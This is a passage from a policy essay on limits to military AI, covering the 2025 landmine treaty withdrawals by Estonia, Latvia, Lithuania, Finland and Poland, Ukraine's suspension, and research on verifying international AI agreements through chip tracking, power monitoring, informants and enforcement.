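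Military AI in Europe is therefore subject to the laws of war, including the duty to review new weapons, and to any rules each country adds. France's defence ethics committee advised in 2021 against fully autonomous lethal weapons, but accepted some autonomy in weapons that stay under human command. In Germany, parliament's budget committee votes on arms purchases above €25 million, so it can refuse to fund a weapon. That is more power than any Chinese legislator has, but it does not prohibit any particular use of AI, and legislators who feel threatened may well vote for the weapon.

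### Five withdrawals from the landmine ban

The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. It is a better test than any limit on military AI, because it is binding and some of its members gave up weapons they valued. Finland, which shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their armed forces needed more freedom in how they defended NATO's eastern flank. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. All five countries promised to keep obeying the laws of war. Russia has never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively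 in Ukraine.

A country that wants to leave must notify the other members, the United Nations Secretary-General and the Security Council, and explain its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice.

| Country | Notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
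| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

A war raised the value of a forbidden weapon and governments dropped the limit, as the competition claim predicts for states without the rule of law. But Finland is near the top of the World Justice Project's index, so weak courts cannot explain its withdrawal. Norway also ranks near the top, belongs to NATO and borders Russia, though for less than 200 kilometres, and it stayed in the treaty and criticised Finland's decision. Many of the roughly 160 remaining members have much weaker courts than Finland, but few have a neighbour like Russia. The threat a country faces seems to predict withdrawal better than the quality of its courts.

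The United States never joined the treaty, and its own limits on mines are presidential policy, like Directive 3000.09. Barack Obama tightened them in 2014, Trump loosened them in 2020, and Joe Biden tightened them again in 2022. But in November 2024 Biden agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which, as a member of the treaty, had promised not to acquire any.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave the treaty the way its neighbours did. Under Article 20, a country that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. President Volodymyr Zelensky approved a withdrawal in June 2025, but in July Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead. It argued that nobody could have foreseen Russia's invasion when Ukraine ratified the treaty in 2005.

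Other members and anti-mine campaigners objected that the treaty has no provision for suspension. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use these mines, and the rule on withdrawing in wartime would be pointless if a country at war could suspend its obligations. International law sometimes releases a state from a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, but states that join a treaty about weapons can be expected to foresee war.

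The American government made a similar objection when Russia suspended New START. Ukraine has a far stronger moral case than Russia, since it is defending itself against an invader that uses the same mines. Still, its decision shows that an elected government fighting for survival may break both a treaty's limits and its rules for leaving. Ukraine acted openly, and other governments could respond.

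### What courts, parliaments and journalists changed

None of these institutions preserved a limit that the government had decided to drop. The five countries' parliaments could have kept the landmine ban, but Estonia's voted 81 to 1 to leave the treaty and Finland's voted 157 to 18. Legislators feared Russia too, much as most parties in Weimar Germany wanted rearmament, and they were not overruled or deceived. In the United States, Lin changed the outcome for Anthropic and its customers, but the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" remained in place.

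Law slowed some of these decisions more than others. About nine months passed between the Baltic ministers' recommendation and the first withdrawals, and six of those months were the treaty's notice period, not a delay imposed by a domestic court. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic on social media within about an hour of each other. Four weeks later, Lin blocked much of what they had ordered. The new contract policy met no comparable delay because Hegseth could adopt it with a memorandum.

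The clearest difference was openness. Russia knew the date from which Finland could lawfully hold mines again, just as Iran knew when the United States had left the nuclear deal. Journalists reported the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic as it happened, and the lawsuit then forced the government to produce Michael's memorandum and emails. Foreign governments can therefore read why the Pentagon wanted the restrictions removed, but they have no similar record of what Chinese officials say to Chinese AI companies about weapons.

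The advocates can fairly point out that none of these cases is a secret breach of a binding treaty by a state with strong courts. But these cases are all public, so a secret breach would not appear among them. Hegseth's memorandum refers to further AI projects in classified annexes, which outsiders cannot check against Directive 3000.09 or any other rule.

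## Whether inspection could replace trust in AI agreements

Researchers who design checks for AI agreements do not rely on any country's courts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the American and Chinese governments could each confirm that the other was keeping an agreement, assuming that either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. The proposed methods suit limits on very large training runs, the months-long computations that produce the most capable AI models. They would reveal little about the software inside a weapon, and other governments would still have to punish any violation that inspection revealed.

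Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of the plan because the members would not trust each other, and inspectors might have to check that training stays within the limits.

### What inspectors could count

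Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record each new chip and follow it to a data centre.

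Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest also have traceable owners, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The chips' locations are less well known. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, had located the data centres holding just 15% of them.

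Large data centres stand out because of their cooling equipment and electricity use. Satellites can reliably find those that draw at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites are much harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings, and a government might manage to hide a larger one.

Inspectors who find a data centre may still not know what it is computing. Its operator could declare each training run, and inspectors could repeat part of the run in a facility that both sides trusted, to see whether they got the same result. They could also compare the total declared work with what the chips were able to do, and any large gap would need an explanation. Power meters and interviews with staff would provide further evidence.

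### What carries over from nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors do similar accounting. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it to check that none has gone into weapons. Baker's study of nuclear verification covered treaties that stop the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, or ban nuclear tests. It found no known major failure in the strongest inspection system for each kind of treaty, but few governments are known to have tried to cheat under these systems. An earlier system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Monitoring only declared data centres would leave the same gap.

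Baker thinks governments could reduce the main obstacles to AI inspection to a level they have accepted for nuclear weapons. One obstacle is secrecy, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Another is cost, but he roughly estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost no more than nuclear inspections, provided the rules covered only heavy computing in data centres. Governments would first need affordable ways to check chips without exposing the models and data on them.

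The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker because governments have treated AI security as a lower priority than nuclear security, so they may accept less intrusive inspections. AI chips also leave less evidence than nuclear material. Uranium particles exposed Iran's old nuclear sites years later, whereas a missing AI chip looks much like any other computer part.

Baker also found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, which suggests starting small. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls as a trial. American officials could check where exported chips are, for example through live video tours of data centres, and learn which methods would suit a later agreement.

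The United States and China have not got as far as inspection. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes their channel for AI incidents, which was still a proposal at the time and involves no inspection. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practices and not become arms control. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, is more hopeful that verification could widen the range of safety commitments the two countries can make.

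### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for methods that could back each other up. They considered only computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. A government would have to show four things:

1. It did the computing it declared.
2. That computing followed the rules.
3. Its declared chips did no other large-scale work.
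4. It has no large collection of undeclared chips.

A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever of these four the inspectors checked least well. The report describes six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their own work | Governments may distrust a rival's chips |
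| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices help show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Limited precision |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
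| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually be confident in such a system, but that cheats could probably get around its three technical layers until research advances considerably. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start sooner. The technical layers would also require a lot of manufacturing, since precise measurement might take a sensor or tap for every chip, or millions of devices. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

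### How soon the methods could be ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to prepare each method.

| Method | Estimated preparation |
|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who identify and count chips | Under 1 year |
| Satellite searches for data centres and chip factories | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
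| Secure processors fitted beside existing chips to report their location | 1–2 years to develop, then about a year to make and fit |
| Chips that report their own location | 2–4 years |
| New AI chips with strong monitoring built in | 3–5 years |

By these estimates, governments willing to admit inspectors would not have to wait for new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspection is the quickest method, but governments dislike it. Even the United States backed away from unrestricted inspections when negotiating over missiles with Moscow.

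Scher and Thiergart also suggest a fairly simple physical limit. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' written questions, but they could not efficiently share the work of a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. But the slow connections might also hamper legitimate uses that move a lot of data, such as generating video.

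### Two tests of power monitoring

Scher and Thiergart doubted that power readings alone could expose a determined cheat, but thought they might work if inspectors first recorded what permitted work looked like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea on one Nvidia chip. He clamped a sensor to its power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answering queries or training a small language model. The detection program learned only from the permitted work, but flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds.

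Kimpson did not test an opponent who adapted to the detector. The method also depends on recordings of the permitted work. If these are incomplete or falsified, it could miss training without giving any sign of trouble.

False alarms could be a problem in a large data centre. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands at once.

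Monitoring a whole building with one meter would be simpler. Training usually alternates between intense calculation and communication about once a second, which gives the building's power use a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter designed to detect this rhythm. It identified at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. Against the best disguise they found, it still caught 87% of runs over a full day. In small-scale training, the operator needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing to get the same result with that disguise.

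These results are encouraging, but Scher and Thiergart want cheating to take about 100 times as long, because a government might pay double or triple for a decisive weapon. The power meter would therefore have to work alongside other checks. Kimpson and colleagues also had no measurements from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger their detector.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on network traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to examine every chip.

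### Models with both civilian and military uses

Dodge and Hochberg think verification is practically impossible because the same AI model can serve civilian and military purposes. In the section of their article that Claude largely wrote, they point out that a model could draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help design a protein on the same day, and an inspector counting equipment would see no difference. In a section they wrote themselves, they add that past treaties "limited the U.S. ability to learn about weapons", while a cheating adversary kept learning.

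A limit on training avoids part of this objection, because inspectors do not need to know what a model is for if the rule covers every model above a certain size. But it would also restrict civilian models, which may be very valuable. The limit could therefore cost the American economy a great deal, while giving up anthrax weapons cost it almost nothing.

A narrower rule could require tests of each model, for example to see whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. Dodge and Hochberg object that companies keep their models secret. Some chips can already run an agreed test on a model without showing the model to the inspector, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic. But current chips may not be secure enough against a hostile government, and tests for dangerous abilities are still crude.

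Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking chips, since they want the United States to keep advanced ones away from China. If officials can track chips well enough to do that, they can also count them for an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg reply that smugglers and cloud services already give Chinese buyers access to restricted chips. This is good evidence that a first count would be incomplete, but weaker evidence that governments could not do better, because none has yet run a central system for tracking chips.

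The objection is much stronger for weapons. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small AI systems may be enough for narrow military tasks. The software that guides a drone can run on a small chip inside it, so inspectors could not detect it by counting data centres. Armies are also unlikely to show rivals their targeting code, and a later update could change the code after an inspection. Limits on the military use of very large models would be easier to check, since those models need data centres.

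The US government says Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that people should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work. Power meters and chip counts could not show whether either army was keeping the promise.

### When a forbidden model needs fewer chips

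Better algorithms and faster chips keep reducing the equipment needed to train a model of a given ability, which weakens chip counting. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country has a million AI chips and inspectors can account for 98% of their work. The other 2% equals the output of 20,000 chips. If a forbidden model needs 100,000 chips for three months, the gap is too small to train one in that time. Once better methods cut the requirement to 10,000 chips, the same gap is large enough to train two.

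Hidden data centres become harder to find for the same reason. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for them to be the first part of verification to fail, while tracking new chips and monitoring declared sites should hold up better. Chinese authorities have not managed to eliminate Bitcoin mining, which can also spread across many small sites.

The drafts Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Satellites can reliably find only groups about 600 times that size or larger, so inspectors would depend almost entirely on chip records and informants.

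Baker and colleagues think no agreement could hold back a particular level of AI ability forever. They think verification could cover the most advanced models for a time, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the technology spreads. This would be useful, but it falls far short of a permanent ban. Governments could gain more time by also limiting chip production.

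### Informants in a closed state

Large AI projects involve many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees meet inspectors regularly in person, and that those who report violations receive rewards and anonymity. Inspectors could also show staff some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that staff could recognise false statements. Many Soviet weapons scientists could not have done this, because their government had kept them ignorant of the treaty they were breaking.

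People in closed states sometimes reveal state secrets, but often late and from abroad, as Vladimir Pasechnik did when he described the Soviet biological weapons programme. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, according to Wasil and colleagues, and inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations.

A private meeting with an inspector does not protect an employee's family from retaliation. A government can also choose loyal staff, watch them closely and take away their passports, as reportedly happened to some DeepSeek employees. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may need to know about the cheating. But people still have to build and maintain the data centre, and each additional accomplice could expose the violation. In a country like China, whistleblowers could make cheating riskier, but other governments could not safely rely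 on them as the main check.

### Who would punish a violation

Inspection raises the chance of detection in the compliance inequality, but it does not supply the penalty. The proposals contain much less about penalties than about inspection. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their report, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what should happen after a violation is discovered.

The nuclear model offers little help with the two most important countries, the United States and China. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect and report, but it has to leave sanctions or military action to the UN Security Council and individual governments. Both countries can veto the Council's decisions, so if a similar agency for AI proved that one of them had cheated, that country could still block the Council from acting.

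The injured government would therefore have to respond itself. Baker and colleagues list options including economic sanctions, export controls, cyberattacks and abandoning its own limits. Most of these also hurt the country that uses them. Resuming unrestricted training is probably the most believable threat, because a government that had fallen behind would want to do so anyway.

That threat works best if inspectors find the violation early. A large training run takes months, so a warning in the first week would give the other side time to react. A warning after the run had finished would be much less useful, because a government that promised to delete an illegal model could keep a copy. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could dismantle its illegal radar in front of witnesses.

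Early evidence of a violation is likely to be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, from requesting an explanation, through closer inspection, to temporarily shutting down the suspect chips. Each step gives an honest government a chance to clear itself, but also gives a dishonest one more time. The other side may also not know whether a company acted alone. The report therefore proposes expecting governments to notice and report violations on their own territory, and treating silence as a sign of complicity. This approach would suit China, where officials moved against illegal CFC-11 factories once the leadership cared enough.

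Some chips could enforce a rule directly by shutting down unless an international authority renewed their licence. Baker and colleagues warn that someone could abuse this power, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to give foreigners a say over chips that its armed forces depend on.

A government could also expel inspectors, as Iran largely did in 2025. Under nuclear treaties, other countries can presume that a state refusing inspection is hiding something, and an AI agreement could adopt the same rule. Expulsion would then serve as a warning, but other governments would still have to decide whether to act on it.
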